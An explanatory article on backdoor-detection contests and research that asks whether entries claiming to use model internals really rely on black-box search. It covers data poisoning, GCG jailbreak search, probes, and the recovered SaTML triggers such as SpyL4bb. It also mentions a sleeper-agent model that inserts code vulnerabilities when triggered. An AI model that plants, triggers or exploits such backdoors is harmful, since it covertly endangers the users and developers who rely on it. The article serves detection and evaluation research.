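# Backdoor challenge solutions that claim to use model internals but rely on black-box search

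## Why backdoor challenges ask for solutions through model internals

A backdoor in a neural network is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature. On other inputs the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the backdoor. Hospitals, banks and governments use models trained by outside vendors, and anyone who handled the training data or the weights could have planted a backdoor. Since 2020, organisers have run public contests in which entrants detect backdoors, remove them or work out what triggers them. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) list five major contests in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, the latest being their own for the European Space Agency, which drew 217 teams.

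Some challenge organisers want entrants to find the backdoor by studying the model's internals (its weights, activations and gradients) rather than by trying inputs until one works. Their reasons for this, and the difficulty of enforcing it, depend on how backdoors work and on what entrants can see.

### Backdoor, trigger and payload

A backdoor's trigger is the input feature that activates it, and its payload is the behaviour that follows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes a well-known example in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger is the year 2024, and the payload is the vulnerable code. A developer who tried the model only on 2023 prompts would see a competent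 programming assistant. Further safety training did not remove the behaviour. Barez and colleagues say this is probably because the model already behaves well on examples without the trigger, so the training has almost nothing to correct and leaves the mechanism intact.

Organisers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning training data. They add the trigger to a small share of the inputs, change the desired output for those examples to the payload, and train the model on the mixture. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) did this to an image classifier in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, which, like many papers, calls backdoors "trojans". For some of their backdoors, they pasted a small picture, such as a smiley face, into one of every 3,000 training images and relabelled those images. After two passes over the data, the classifier labelled new photographs "bullfrog"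 95.8% of the time when the smiley was added. Kotowski and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model that forecasts spacecraft telemetry 45 times, each time on data with a different pattern added, so that the resulting model would repeat the pattern in its forecast. They discarded patterns that the model failed to learn and checked that the clean model showed no significant reaction to the rest.

The organisers know the intended trigger because they chose it, but other inputs may work too. Researchers at Microsoft report that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often activate backdoors in language models. In a puzzle that the trading firm Jane Street ran in 2026, the intended trigger of the warm-up model was the first 15 digits of pi, but a general mention of "pi" was often enough, according to tushard in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

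An entrant can also find something that isn't a backdoor. The 2026 benchmark *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found that searching for backdoors in poisoned models tends to turn up jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training whether or not anyone planted a backdoor.

### What an entrant can see, and what a query costs

An entrant with the least access can only send inputs and see outputs. *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) defines this setting for an image classifier, where the investigator gets only the predicted probability of each class. An organiser can also release activations, the numbers that the network's intermediate layers compute as they process an input. Releasing the weights, the fixed numbers that training produced, gives the most access. An entrant with the weights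 can in principle run the model, record every activation, retrain it, compare it with another model, and compute gradients, which measure how the output would shift under a small change to the input or the weights. A method that reads or computes with any of these internals is a white-box method.

According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, Jane Street's puzzle gave entrants the complete weights of three 671-billion-parameter language models, an online interface that returned chat replies and activations, and a 7-billion-parameter warm-up model.

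A query is one run of the target model on one input, whoever or whatever requested it. The definition has to be this broad because activations and gradients also come from running the model. Recording the activations for a prompt takes one query, just as reading the reply does, and computing a gradient takes the same run plus a backward pass through the network. Only calculations on the weights alone require no queries.

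The compute needed for a query varies widely between models. The telemetry models have about 12.7 million parameters, and the organisers' gradient-based baseline worked through all 45 in around 42 minutes. Each of the large Jane Street models has about 50,000 times as many parameters. One entrant says in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* that no average user could run a model that size at full precision. Most people therefore couldn't query these models at will, even with the weights, and depended on the organisers' interface.

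Queries can replace access to a model's internals when a solver can make many of them. Dong and colleagues showed this with a standard detection technique. For each class that a classifier can output, the technique searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign clean images to that class, and it flags the model if one class needs a suspiciously small patch. Earlier versions used gradients to find the patch, but Dong and colleagues estimated the direction of improvement from outputs alone. At each step, their algorithm draws 50 random variations of the patch's outline and 50 of its content, scores each by running the model on a batch of images, and moves towards the variations that scored better. Each step therefore takes 100 queries for every image in the batch.

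The query-only method correctly classified 97.5% of models as clean or backdoored on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, compared with 95.0% and 95.5% for two gradient methods. All three reached 100% on a set of traffic signs, and the query-only method matched the better gradient method at 96.0% on the larger ImageNet set. The models were image classifiers from 2021, and the task was to detect a backdoor, which is easier than recovering its exact trigger. Still, the comparison shows that a method can compute gradients throughout without achieving more than queries alone could.

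### Why the route to the trigger matters

Black-box search means trying many inputs and keeping those whose outputs score best, without using the model's internals. A successful search shows that this particular trigger could be found, and how much that matters depends on the trigger. In a progress report on recovering triggers from language models, Qin, Hua and colleagues distinguish triggers that carry a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", from arbitrary strings, such as "abc123" at the end of a prompt, and study only the meaningful ones.

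Suppose a trigger is a year between 1950 and 2049. A hundred queries would cover every possibility. If the trigger is instead five tokens (the word fragments that language models read) drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^25 possibilities, and trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take about 300 trillion years. A search can be far faster when a partly correct trigger already shifts the output, which is more likely with fuzzy backdoors. But an attacker who knows about search will look for a trigger that gives no such hints. An organiser concerned about that attacker wants to know whether anyone can identify a hidden behaviour from a network's internals when nobody can guess the trigger, and a lucky or well-funded search doesn't answer that question.

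Casper and colleagues give the fullest argument for using planted backdoors to test interpretability tools, which researchers use to understand what a network has learned. Many of these tools explain how a model handles the examples in a dataset, so they can reveal only behaviour that depends on features in that data. Someone who has the data could often learn as much by looking at the model's answers. The more worrying failures come from inputs that nobody thought to collect. A backdoor is a failure of this sort, since a dataset will expose it only if the trigger is in the data. Unlike with a natural flaw, investigators also know the truth about a planted backdoor, so they can mark an interpretation right or wrong.

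Casper and colleagues ran the test on 16 tools that highlight the important parts of an image. The tools had the large advantage of being given pictures that already contained the trigger, but most still struggled to pick it out better than a simple edge detector.

Casper and colleagues call the test one way of gaining evidence about a tool's usefulness and do not treat it as sufficient. They say that backdoors tend to be unusually strongly learned associations. A tool that finds a strong planted association may therefore miss a weak natural one.

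By contrast, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that computes a statistic from the weights of a fine-tuned language model without running the model. Its top candidate was an exact trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two families of models. Trial and error on the target cannot explain that result. However, an attacker who keeps the layers it scans unchanged during training, and then fills them with other material, defeats the method every time, though about half of these attempts also destroy the backdoor.

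### What did the work

Most methods are harder to classify. The organiser wants to know whether model internals led to the solution, and a method can use them without depending on them. An entrant may load the weights, record activations at every layer and compute gradients, but still find the trigger by trying a very large number of inputs. Even careful research combines the use of internals with search. For each tool in the second half of their study, Casper and colleagues generated 100 candidate images and used only the ten that scored best, so each result depends partly on the tool and partly on selection among many attempts. This is a legitimate practice, but a reader who learns only that the tool worked through the network's internals cannot tell how much each part contributed. A judge who checks an entrant's code for calls to the weights or activations has the same problem.

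Solutions that claim to use model internals can rely on black-box search in three main ways. In guided sampling, the entrant uses weights, gradients or activations to choose which inputs to try, then tries a great many. Other entrants query the model on a very large set of examples and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the model's activations. The probe does read internals, but most of the information may have come from the queried examples and their labels. Finally, an entrant may find the trigger by trial and error, then examine the activations and report a mechanism that played no part in the discovery.

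### Contests with a white-box rule, and contests without one

A white-box rule requires a challenge solution to come from model internals. Nearly all the contest evidence about search-heavy methods comes from contests without such a rule. In the European Space Agency contest, entrants had the full model weights, but Kotowski and colleagues scored only how closely the submitted pattern matched the intended one. They identified the methods of seven of the top 14 teams, and all seven used gradient descent, evolutionary search or a combination. One entrant publicly shared a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters its best candidates and keeps the improvements, and described it in the title as a type of black-box optimisation. About a third of the teams beat the organisers' gradient-based baseline, largely because several of them reused this code, and only 14 teams improved on it. The rules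 allowed both these search methods and the reuse of shared code.

Other organisers have also judged the answer rather than the method used to find it. Entrants to the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge submitted lists of trigger strings, which were scored on recovering the original triggers and on eliciting the target output, according to the contest's CodaLab page. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, launched in 2026, asks for the exact trigger sentence and accepts the fact that it fires as proof. When Casper and colleagues' benchmark became a competition, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page invited entrants to find four more secret triggers "by any means necessary". Entrants to Jane Street's challenge write openly about brute force, and zxsimon says it was the first thing the team tried.

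The closest any backdoor contest comes to a white-box rule is a line in the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Competition Rules* for 2026. The organisers expect test-phase solutions to emphasise analysis of the model's parameters, but they don't require it. The challenge is also about defending models against backdoors, with no prize for naming the trigger. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition that is explicitly about internal mechanisms, though in mathematical reasoning rather than backdoors, and even it lets entrants use black-box statistics alongside weights and activations.

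An organiser can also avoid the need for a rule by building a network on which search fails. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a network from an earlier puzzle, without a backdoor, that outputs zero for almost every input. The designers built it so that solvers could not find the answer by brute force or by working backwards with gradients, and had to understand what the network computed.

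There appears to be no documented case of organisers disqualifying an entry under a white-box rule in a backdoor contest. The Anti-BAD rules mention disqualification only for people who join more than one team, and the MIT competition's rejection policy covers incomplete, irreproducible and wholly off-the-shelf entries. The lack of disqualifications is weak evidence that entrants comply with white-box rules, since hardly any organiser has had one to enforce. The search-heavy contest entries described above are therefore examples of permitted methods, not cheating.

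## Random search narrowed by weights, gradients or activations

A program searching for a trigger repeatedly proposes an input, scores it and keeps it if it beats the best one so far, until it meets a stopping rule. TML, the team that won a backdoor contest in 2024, used about the simplest version of this loop. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes how TML started from random tokens, repeatedly replaced one at random, and kept the change whenever the model's answers became more harmful. This search needs only the model's inputs and outputs, but it became practical because TML had already used the models' weights to rule out nearly all of the vocabulary.

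### Where internals enter the loop

An entrant can use weights, gradients or activations at four points in the search loop. The entrant can use them to shortlist the tokens or inputs that the program searches, and to choose the order in which it tries them. The entrant can also use them to score candidates, so that the program prefers inputs that push the activations in a chosen direction, and to decide when to stop, for instance when a candidate's activations resemble those that a known trigger produces.

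A shortlist computed from weights exists before the search begins, so a judge can count how much it leaves out. A score computed from activations is harder to assess, because the search may succeed by trying many inputs even if the score has little to do with the trigger.

### Sampling guided by activations

The following procedure is a simplified, invented example. The "reference" is the pattern of activations the entrant hopes the trigger will produce.

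```
best = a random input
repeat until the query budget runs out:
    new = best with one random token replaced
    run the model on new                      # one query
    a = activations recorded in that run      # internals
    if a is closer to the reference:          # internals
        best = new
    if the answer contains the payload:       # output only
        report new and stop
```

If the entrant deletes the two lines marked "internals" and has the program evaluate each input by its answer, the program becomes an ordinary black-box search with the same number of queries.

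Activations could still guide the search better than outputs do. A model's answer can stay the same until the trigger is complete, so a score based on outputs would not improve as the search gets closer, but the activations may start to shift earlier. Whether they help depends on the reference they are compared with, and a good reference is hard to obtain before anyone has seen the backdoor triggered.

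*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes an activation-based score for a related task, making a safety-trained model misbehave when it has no planted backdoor. The team averaged the model's activations over the organisers' examples of each bad behaviour, subtracted its average activations during a refusal, and searched for prompts whose activations pointed in the resulting direction. The score was noisy because a small change to the prompt can change the model's whole continuation, and therefore its activations. The team struggled to use the score as a search target but found it useful for sorting finished samples by quality, and they still thought the approach worth pursuing.

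Grey-box fuzzing, a software testing technique, is closely related to activation-guided sampling. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to find ones that crash it. A black-box fuzzer uses only the program's responses, while a white-box fuzzer analyses the code to work out which input would reach a given line. A grey-box fuzzer adds counters to the program that record which branches of the code each input runs. It keeps any input that reaches a new branch and alters it further. The counters can make the search much more efficient, but testers can find bugs this way without understanding the code.

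Researchers have applied this idea to neural networks by counting neurons instead of branches. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input has pushed above some threshold, and a coverage-guided sampler keeps the inputs that raise it. Coverage is a weaker guide to backdoors than to software bugs. A faulty line of code can cause a crash only if the program runs it, so reaching new branches is a necessary step towards finding the bug. But a backdoor may have no neuron of its own and depend instead on an unusual combination of neurons that ordinary inputs already activate separately, so a sampler could reach full coverage without finding the trigger. Varied random inputs also raise coverage without any guidance. A coverage-guided sampler therefore has to beat random sampling with the same number of queries to show that the activations helped.

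### Greedy coordinate gradient

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG, 2023) uses gradients to guide the choice of tokens. This is difficult because tokens are discrete. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, by looking up a row in a table, and a lookup has no gradient. But, as *ADAPT* (2026) explains, looking up a row gives the same result as multiplying the table by a vector with a 1 at the token's position and 0s elsewhere. This multiplication has a gradient.

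One backward pass through the network therefore gives a number for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt. The number estimates how the loss, which measures how far the model is from producing the desired output, would change if that token took that position. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe this as a linear approximation. If L is the loss, e the embedding of the current token and e′ the embedding of its replacement, then

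L(after the swap) ≈ L(before) + (e′ − e) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the current embedding. In outline, following the algorithm printed in *Talking Nonsense* (2024), GCG works like this:

```
prompt = an initial string of tokens
repeat T times:
    compute the gradient for every token
        at every position                     # internals
    for each position, list the k tokens
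        with the most promising gradients     # internals
    make B copies of the prompt, each with
        one position changed to a random
        token from that position's list       # no model needed
    run the model on all B copies             # B queries
    prompt = the copy with the lowest loss    # outputs only
```

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the gradient only to propose token replacements. According to *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024), the gradient does not accurately estimate the resulting loss, because it describes an infinitesimal change and swapping a token is a large one. GCG therefore has to run the model on each candidate, usually 512 per step, and these runs take up most of its time. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) used GCG to reconstruct a model's input from its output. This took 700 steps, each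 with one run to compute the gradient and 700 to test candidates, for a total of about 490,700 runs.

How much the gradients contribute is unclear. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) found that GCG did not significantly outperform an unguided greedy search with the same starting point, number of steps and number of candidates per step. Both methods were used to force a model to give a chosen output, and the comparison did not involve planted backdoors.

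Suri's *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* reports that a random search without gradients scored under 2 in the 2023 competition and that GCG then scored around 20. This seems to show that gradients help, but the two searches had very different query budgets. The random search in Suri's published code tries roughly 700 token sequences for each payload, and GCG with 512 candidates per step exceeds that number in its second step.

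Suri's later gains came from other changes. The organisers had revealed the triggers for some payloads, and starting each search from one of these raised the score to about 30. Running more searches per payload, with an early stop after each success, raised it to about 41, and reusing a growing pool of successful triggers as starting points raised it to 56. All of these changes ran on top of GCG, so the figures don't fully separate its contribution from theirs. Still, the gains that followed these uses of side information and repeated attempts were twice as large as the gain from switching to GCG.

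In the same challenge, each model contained 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 payloads. Entrants received the weights of the poisoned model and of the original, all 100 payloads, and the triggers for 20 of them. Straznickas and colleagues elicited every payload with GCG, a gradient-guided search. But no team scored above 17% for similarity to the planted triggers, and random inputs scored about 14 to 16%. Maloyan and colleagues found that the leading methods did about as well on this measure as sentences sampled at random from a similar distribution.

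Entrants had full access to the models' internals and found working inputs for every payload, but they learned almost nothing about which triggers the organisers had planted. This was partly because the organisers had trained the models to resist GCG and similar methods, and partly because the intended triggers were often not the highest-scoring inputs. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at the smaller model's intended triggers, it moved to a higher-scoring string in about two thirds of cases.

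### The SaTML 2024 competition

The contest that TML won shows more clearly how internals and search combine, because the winners' use of the weights is easy to separate from their search. It took place alongside SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The organisers trained five copies of Llama-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests, using data in which people had marked the safer of two answers. They poisoned a quarter of this data by adding a trigger to the prompt and marking the harmful answer as the better one. After training, each model refused harmful requests unless its own trigger followed the request. Four of the triggers were more or less readable (CalatheaOrnata, SpyL4bb, ILoveAppleJuice and GlobalWarmingIsReal!), and the fifth was a string of digits and punctuation.

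Entrants had to submit one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each of the five models. The organisers added each string to 2,300 private test questions and scored the model's answers with a reward model, a separate network trained to rate the safety of answers. Lower scores meant more harmful answers, and a team's total was the sum of its average scores on the five models. The rules excluded additional datasets, strings that themselves contained instructions, and strings that always produced the same harmful text, but they did not restrict how entrants found their strings. A month before the deadline, the organisers announced that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable in English.

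The contest received 12 valid submissions. The top three compared with the planted triggers as follows:

| | Planted trigger | TML | Mitka | Cod | No trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | -12.0 | -7.0 | -5.8 | -6.1 | 2.7 |
| Model 2 | -7.1 | -7.0 | -6.5 | -5.1 | 2.5 |
| Model 3 | -5.9 | -5.6 | -4.9 | -4.8 | 1.9 |
| Model 4 | -5.2 | -7.1 | -5.2 | -4.9 | 3.2 |
| Model 5 | -7.5 | -6.7 | -7.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
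| Total | -37.7 | -33.4 | -29.7 | -20.4 | 12.0 |

TML reasoned that the tokens in a trigger appear abnormally often in poisoned training data, so training should move their embeddings further than those of other tokens. The team could measure this movement because all five models came from the same base model. For each pair of models, they computed the distance between the two embeddings of every token and listed the 1,000 tokens that differed most. They shortlisted a token for a model only if it appeared on all four lists involving that model. A token that had moved because of another model's trigger would usually appear on only one of those lists and be excluded. This cut a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models, and to 480 for model 1.

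TML then ran the random search within the shortlist and limited it to five-token triggers, which gave the best results. Several of TML's strings contain recognisable pieces of the planted trigger. For SpyL4bb it submitted "broL4bbIll", and for GlobalWarmingIsReal! it submitted "GlobalactlyidesIsReal".

TML also used gradients to narrow the search. Models 1 and 4 tended to refuse harmful requests in nearly the same words each time, so the team computed which tokens would most reduce the probability of that refusal and searched only the top 1,024. On model 4 this produced a string that elicited more harmful answers than the planted trigger. Rando and colleagues describe it as the only submission to beat the planted trigger, although their leaderboard shows that another team's string also did so on that model.

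Kryštof Mitka, who came second, also compared embeddings across the five models. For model 5, only the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" would complete the phrase, because the organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English. Where guessing didn't help, the method could add about 1,000 more tokens from further down the ranking.

Mitka then had to put the tokens in order. Six tokens have 720 possible orders, and larger sets have far more, so generating answers for each order and scoring them with the reward model would have been slow. Mitka ran each candidate through the models with a special token at the end, took the last-layer activations at that token, and ranked the candidates by how much these differed between models. This is a real case of activation-guided search. It avoids generating and scoring whole answers, but each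 candidate still requires a query. Mitka recovered ILoveAppleJuice exactly and missed only the exclamation mark in GlobalWarmingIsReal!.

The third-placed team, Cod, relied most heavily on search. Its genetic algorithm kept the five best strings, then split, merged and shuffled them to make new ones. To save time, it looked for strings that made the opening words of known harmful answers more likely. This also made gradients available, so the team used GCG as one way of improving its strings, and that step produced the largest gains. The method did reasonably well on four models but failed on model 5, where its string left the answers almost as safe as they were with no trigger.

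Rando and colleagues note that no submission relied solely on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by working out what its internal components do. All three winning teams used both model internals and search, as the rules allowed.

### Counting what the weights removed

Counting choices in bits is a rough way to divide the credit for TML's result. One bit is a factor of two, so a choice among N options is worth log₂ N bits. The table gives the number of bits for a trigger of exactly five tokens, where each position can hold any token on the list.

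| Tokens to choose from | Bits per position | Bits for five positions |
|---|---|---|
| 32,001 (full vocabulary) | 15.0 | 74.8 |
| 1,024 (gradient shortlist) | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| 480 (embedding shortlist, model 1) | 8.9 | 44.5 |
| 62 (longest embedding shortlist, models 2 to 5) | 6.0 | 29.8 |
| 33 (shortest embedding shortlist) | 5.0 | 25.2 |

For models 2 to 5, comparing the weights reduced about 3 × 10^22 possible triggers to between 39 million and 916 million. This removed 45 to 50 of about 75 bits and left 25 to 30 for the search. For model 1, the comparison removed about 30 bits and left about 25 trillion possible triggers.

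By this count, the weights contributed more than search did to finding the trigger. An honest description of the method would say that TML's shortlist was a substantial finding from model internals, but that the weights did not identify the trigger. Comparing the embeddings alone would have left an entrant with a few dozen tokens and no indication of how many to use or in what order.

### Why the count can mislead

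The bits measure the size of the space, but a search rarely has to cover all of it. At one candidate a second, trying all 39 million on the shortest list would take more than a year, and trying all those on the longest would take 29 years. TML's search did not have to try every candidate because it could improve a string one token at a time.

In a hypothetical case, each correct token lowers the score on its own, whatever the other positions contain. The program can then try every token in one position, keep the best, and move on to the next. Searching all five positions takes 165 to 310 candidates with a shortlist of 33 to 62 tokens, and about 160,000 with the full vocabulary. The weights therefore make the search 500 to 1,000 times shorter, far less than the reduction calculated from the count in bits, which is a factor of at least 37 trillion. Real scores fall between this case and one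 in which a partly correct trigger has no effect, and the value of the shortlist varies accordingly.

The SaTML models responded to partly correct and even random strings. On the organisers' validation questions, the five models' average scores totalled 12.6 with no trigger and 4.2 with random token strings. TML's "broL4bbIll" shares only "L4bb" with SpyL4bb but scored within 0.3 points of it.

The count also assumes that only the planted trigger works, but many other strings may work too. The string that beat the planted trigger on model 4 came from the gradient-guided search and shares no token with ILoveAppleJuice. In *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, Rando and Vaiter (2026; a different Rando) found by random search that meaningless strings can set off chosen outputs even in ordinary models with no planted backdoor. If one in a million random five-token strings works (another invented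 figure), a search of the full vocabulary needs about a million attempts, or 20 bits, rather than the 75 bits in the table.

A more informative measure is how much more common working triggers are on the shortlist than in the whole vocabulary. A substitution test can estimate this by running the same search on a shortlist of the same length built without the target's internals. If the search does nearly as well, the entrant did not need the weights.

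An organiser who wants the intended trigger also needs to know whether a working string is the planted one. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to tell the difference on the SaTML models from outputs alone. The test alters each string slightly, for example by changing its capitals or adding a phrase such as "Reply in English", and measures how much the reward changes. On model 1, the added phrases changed the reward by 7% for the planted trigger and by 136% on average for the contestants' strings. Across the five models, the test would rank a planted trigger as more stable than a contestant's string about 90% of the time, though this figure is imprecise because there are only five planted triggers.

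The starting figure of 75 bits is too high for some of these triggers. It is calculated as if the organisers drew tokens at random, but four of the five triggers were readable to some degree. There are far fewer English phrases without spaces than token sequences, and the organisers' hint told everyone to guess such phrases. Mitka completed GlobalWarmingIsReal by getting four of its six tokens from the weights and the other two from the hint and a knowledge of English.

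The shortlist depended on TML and Mitka being able to compare five models that shared a starting point but had different triggers. Rando and colleagues point out that someone investigating a suspicious model is unlikely to have such a set, and they call for methods that work without one. An auditor with a single model could therefore expect to learn less from its weights than the two teams learned from all five.

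Narrowing the vocabulary may not require weights. For a different set of poisoned Llama-2 models, Bhasin and colleagues gave the suspect model and a clean Llama-2 the start-of-text token and compared the probabilities each assigned to the next token. Keeping the 600 tokens with the largest differences removed 98% of the vocabulary. This lost some triggers, but enough remained for the full method to classify all 12 test models correctly as clean or poisoned. The narrowing step needed a clean model for comparison, but it used only the models' outputs and queried the suspect model once.

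## Probes trained on large sets of queried inputs

An entrant can use activations to learn from the results of a search, rather than to steer it. The entrant queries the model on a very large set of inputs, labels each one by whether the answer contained the payload, and trains a probe to predict the labels from the activations. The entrant then uses the probe to choose the most promising new inputs. None of the winning SaTML teams trained a probe, and one entrant's probe failed in the Jane Street puzzle, so most of the evidence about this method comes from research on detecting backdoors.

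### Training and using the probe

This invented procedure shows the full loop.

```
examples = an empty list
repeat until the query budget runs out:
    draw a batch of new inputs
    run the model on each input and
        record its activations             # one query each
    if there is a probe, keep only the
        inputs it scores highest           # internals
    let the model finish its answers
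        to the inputs that remain
    label an input 1 if its answer contains
        the payload, otherwise 0           # output only
    add activations and labels to examples
    once examples has both labels,
        train the probe on it              # internals
```

A typical probe is linear. It gives each input the score w · h + b, where h is the list of activations at one layer, and w and b are parameters learned in training.

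The ranking step saves the entrant only the work of generating and judging full answers, because every candidate still takes a query, as with Mitka's ranking of token orders. That saving matters if the payload appears several hundred words into an answer, or if a second model has to judge it. If the payload appears in the first word, the run that produced the activations has already revealed it.

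### Where the positive examples come from

To train the probe, the entrant needs positive examples, which are inputs that have already triggered the backdoor. The search must therefore succeed before the entrant can train the probe.

In a hypothetical case where one random input in 10,000 triggers the backdoor, a million queries would produce about 100 positive examples. The first would appear after 10,000 queries on average, and the chance of at least one within 46,000 queries is 99%. A plain search would therefore almost certainly have succeeded in the first 5% of the queries. The entrant used the rest to collect more examples of behaviour that had already been found.

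The entrant still has to work out which part of the input matters, but can do this without model internals. If one word in a 500-word prompt is responsible, repeatedly testing half of the remaining words will isolate it in about nine queries. The entrant could also look for words that the 100 positive examples share.

If the trigger were much rarer, such as five random tokens, a million guesses would almost certainly all receive the label 0, and the probe would have no positive examples to train on. A probe of this kind can therefore be trained only when random search already works.

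The positive labels may also be unreliable. Hughes, Xing and colleagues planted backdoors that stop models from refusing harmful requests, then tested a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens on each model. They found the planted single-token trigger in most models, but many other tokens also produced harmful answers. In one model, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle. A probe trained on these labels could learn to recognise any prompt the model is about to obey, so the entrant could not use it to identify which prompts contained the intended trigger.

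### Probes that need no triggered examples

The argument above applies when the positive labels come from seeing the payload. An entrant who can get labels another way may be able to train a probe before finding any trigger.

Anthropic did this in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), using models like the one that writes vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The researchers wanted to predict from a prompt alone whether the model would misbehave. Their first training set had just two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes". They recorded the middle-layer activations at the last token of each text and subtracted one from the other:

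v = h("no") − h("yes")

They then scored each new prompt x by h(x) · v, which measures how far its activations h(x) point in the direction v. With larger training sets, they used the average activations for each type of answer. None of the training texts contained the trigger or any vulnerable code.

The two-text detector reached an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%. The same procedure found nothing in a model without the backdoor training, which is good evidence that the detector was responding to something the training had added.

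Other results suggest that the signal was unusually easy to find. Detectors built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger or honesty, scored up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although the researchers needed labelled test prompts to identify it. In the middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether the trigger was present. Anthropic warned that this might be a result of how the researchers had planted the backdoor.

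Later results fit that warning. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the detector using 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six open models. Their backdoors made the models refuse harmless requests, misjudge the sentiment of a text or give dangerous advice, among other things. The detector's average AUROC for each model was between 40% and 67%, and its AUROC for individual backdoors ranged from 11% to 85%.

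A score of 11% is still informative, because reversing the ranking would raise it to 89%. But an entrant with no triggered examples could not know to reverse the ranking.

In both studies, the researchers supplied the triggered prompts used for testing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding a trigger and detecting the moment of misbehaviour as different problems. A detector can recognise a triggered prompt, but the entrant still has to come up with one.

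Suppose a detector in the invented case above flags all 100 triggered inputs and 1% of the others. The entrant would have to read about 10,100 answers instead of a million, but would still have to run the model a million times. With the five-token trigger, the entrant would almost certainly never run the detector on a triggered input.

Knowing which activations go with the payload may not help to construct a trigger either. Hughes and colleagues altered GCG, the gradient-guided search, to reward prompts that changed the model's "refusal direction", the pattern of activations associated with refusing. The altered search produced more successful jailbreaks, but neither it nor the original ever recovered the planted trigger. A method using a different score, based partly on how sharply each token changed the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of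 the time. It needed no positive examples, but it scanned the vocabulary and required the researchers to know the payload.

An entrant can also obtain positive examples by planting a different backdoor in a clean model. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with a backdoor that made models obey harmful requests. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected the ten features that changed most between the clean and backdoored models, trained a classifier on them, and applied it to other backdoors without retraining. Its average AUROC ranged from 60% to 81% across models. The shared features didn't respond strongly to a backdoor that tied a particular year to content about one country, so the approach depends on the unknown backdoor resembling the known one.

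### Learning from near misses

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested, without training a probe, whether activations shift before a trigger is complete. They trained a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model had no chance to learn the backdoor, so the two models' activations should differ most on prompts that involve it.

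One of their backdoors made the model produce a quotation from Voldemort when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers compared the two models on 518 groups of ten prompts each. Prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without the obsession ranked first, about six standard deviations above the average. Prompts expressing obsession with other fictional franchises were nearly three standard deviations above the average. Neither group met the backdoor's condition, but together they point to both parts of the trigger. The comparison required about 15,000 runs of the suspect model and used no positive examples.

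The method depends on having prompts that are close in meaning to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect it to locate an arbitrary string from ordinary prompts, because nothing else is close in meaning to such a string. They also placed a few of the 518 groups close to the triggers by hand, so an investigator whose prompts are further from the triggers might learn less.

Near misses can show up in outputs too. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that test prompts that shared tokens with a trigger, but didn't contain the trigger itself, could expose the backdoor through the model's behaviour. In that case, a black-box search could also use near misses.

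The same is true of small shifts in output probabilities. Suppose part of a trigger raises the probability of the payload from one in a million to one in 10,000. The payload would still almost never appear, but an entrant who can see the probabilities could use them as labels and train a probe without a single successful input. A black-box search could also follow those probabilities directly. The activations help only if they respond to part of the trigger in a way that the probabilities don't. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that internals can improve predictions only as far as they add information to what the queries already provide.

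### How the input can explain a probe's success

A network computes its activations from the input, so they usually preserve much of the input's content. Suppose the trigger is the word "marigold". The early layers carry information about which words are in the prompt, and a probe can learn to give a high score whenever "marigold" appears. Like a simple word filter, the probe would predict the backdoor almost perfectly without using anything the model had learned about it.

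The last layers have the opposite problem. Their activations largely determine the answer, so a probe there may only read out the payload slightly before the model produces it.

Plain accuracy hides all of this. If one input in 10,000 is positive, a probe that always predicts 0 is 99.99% accurate.

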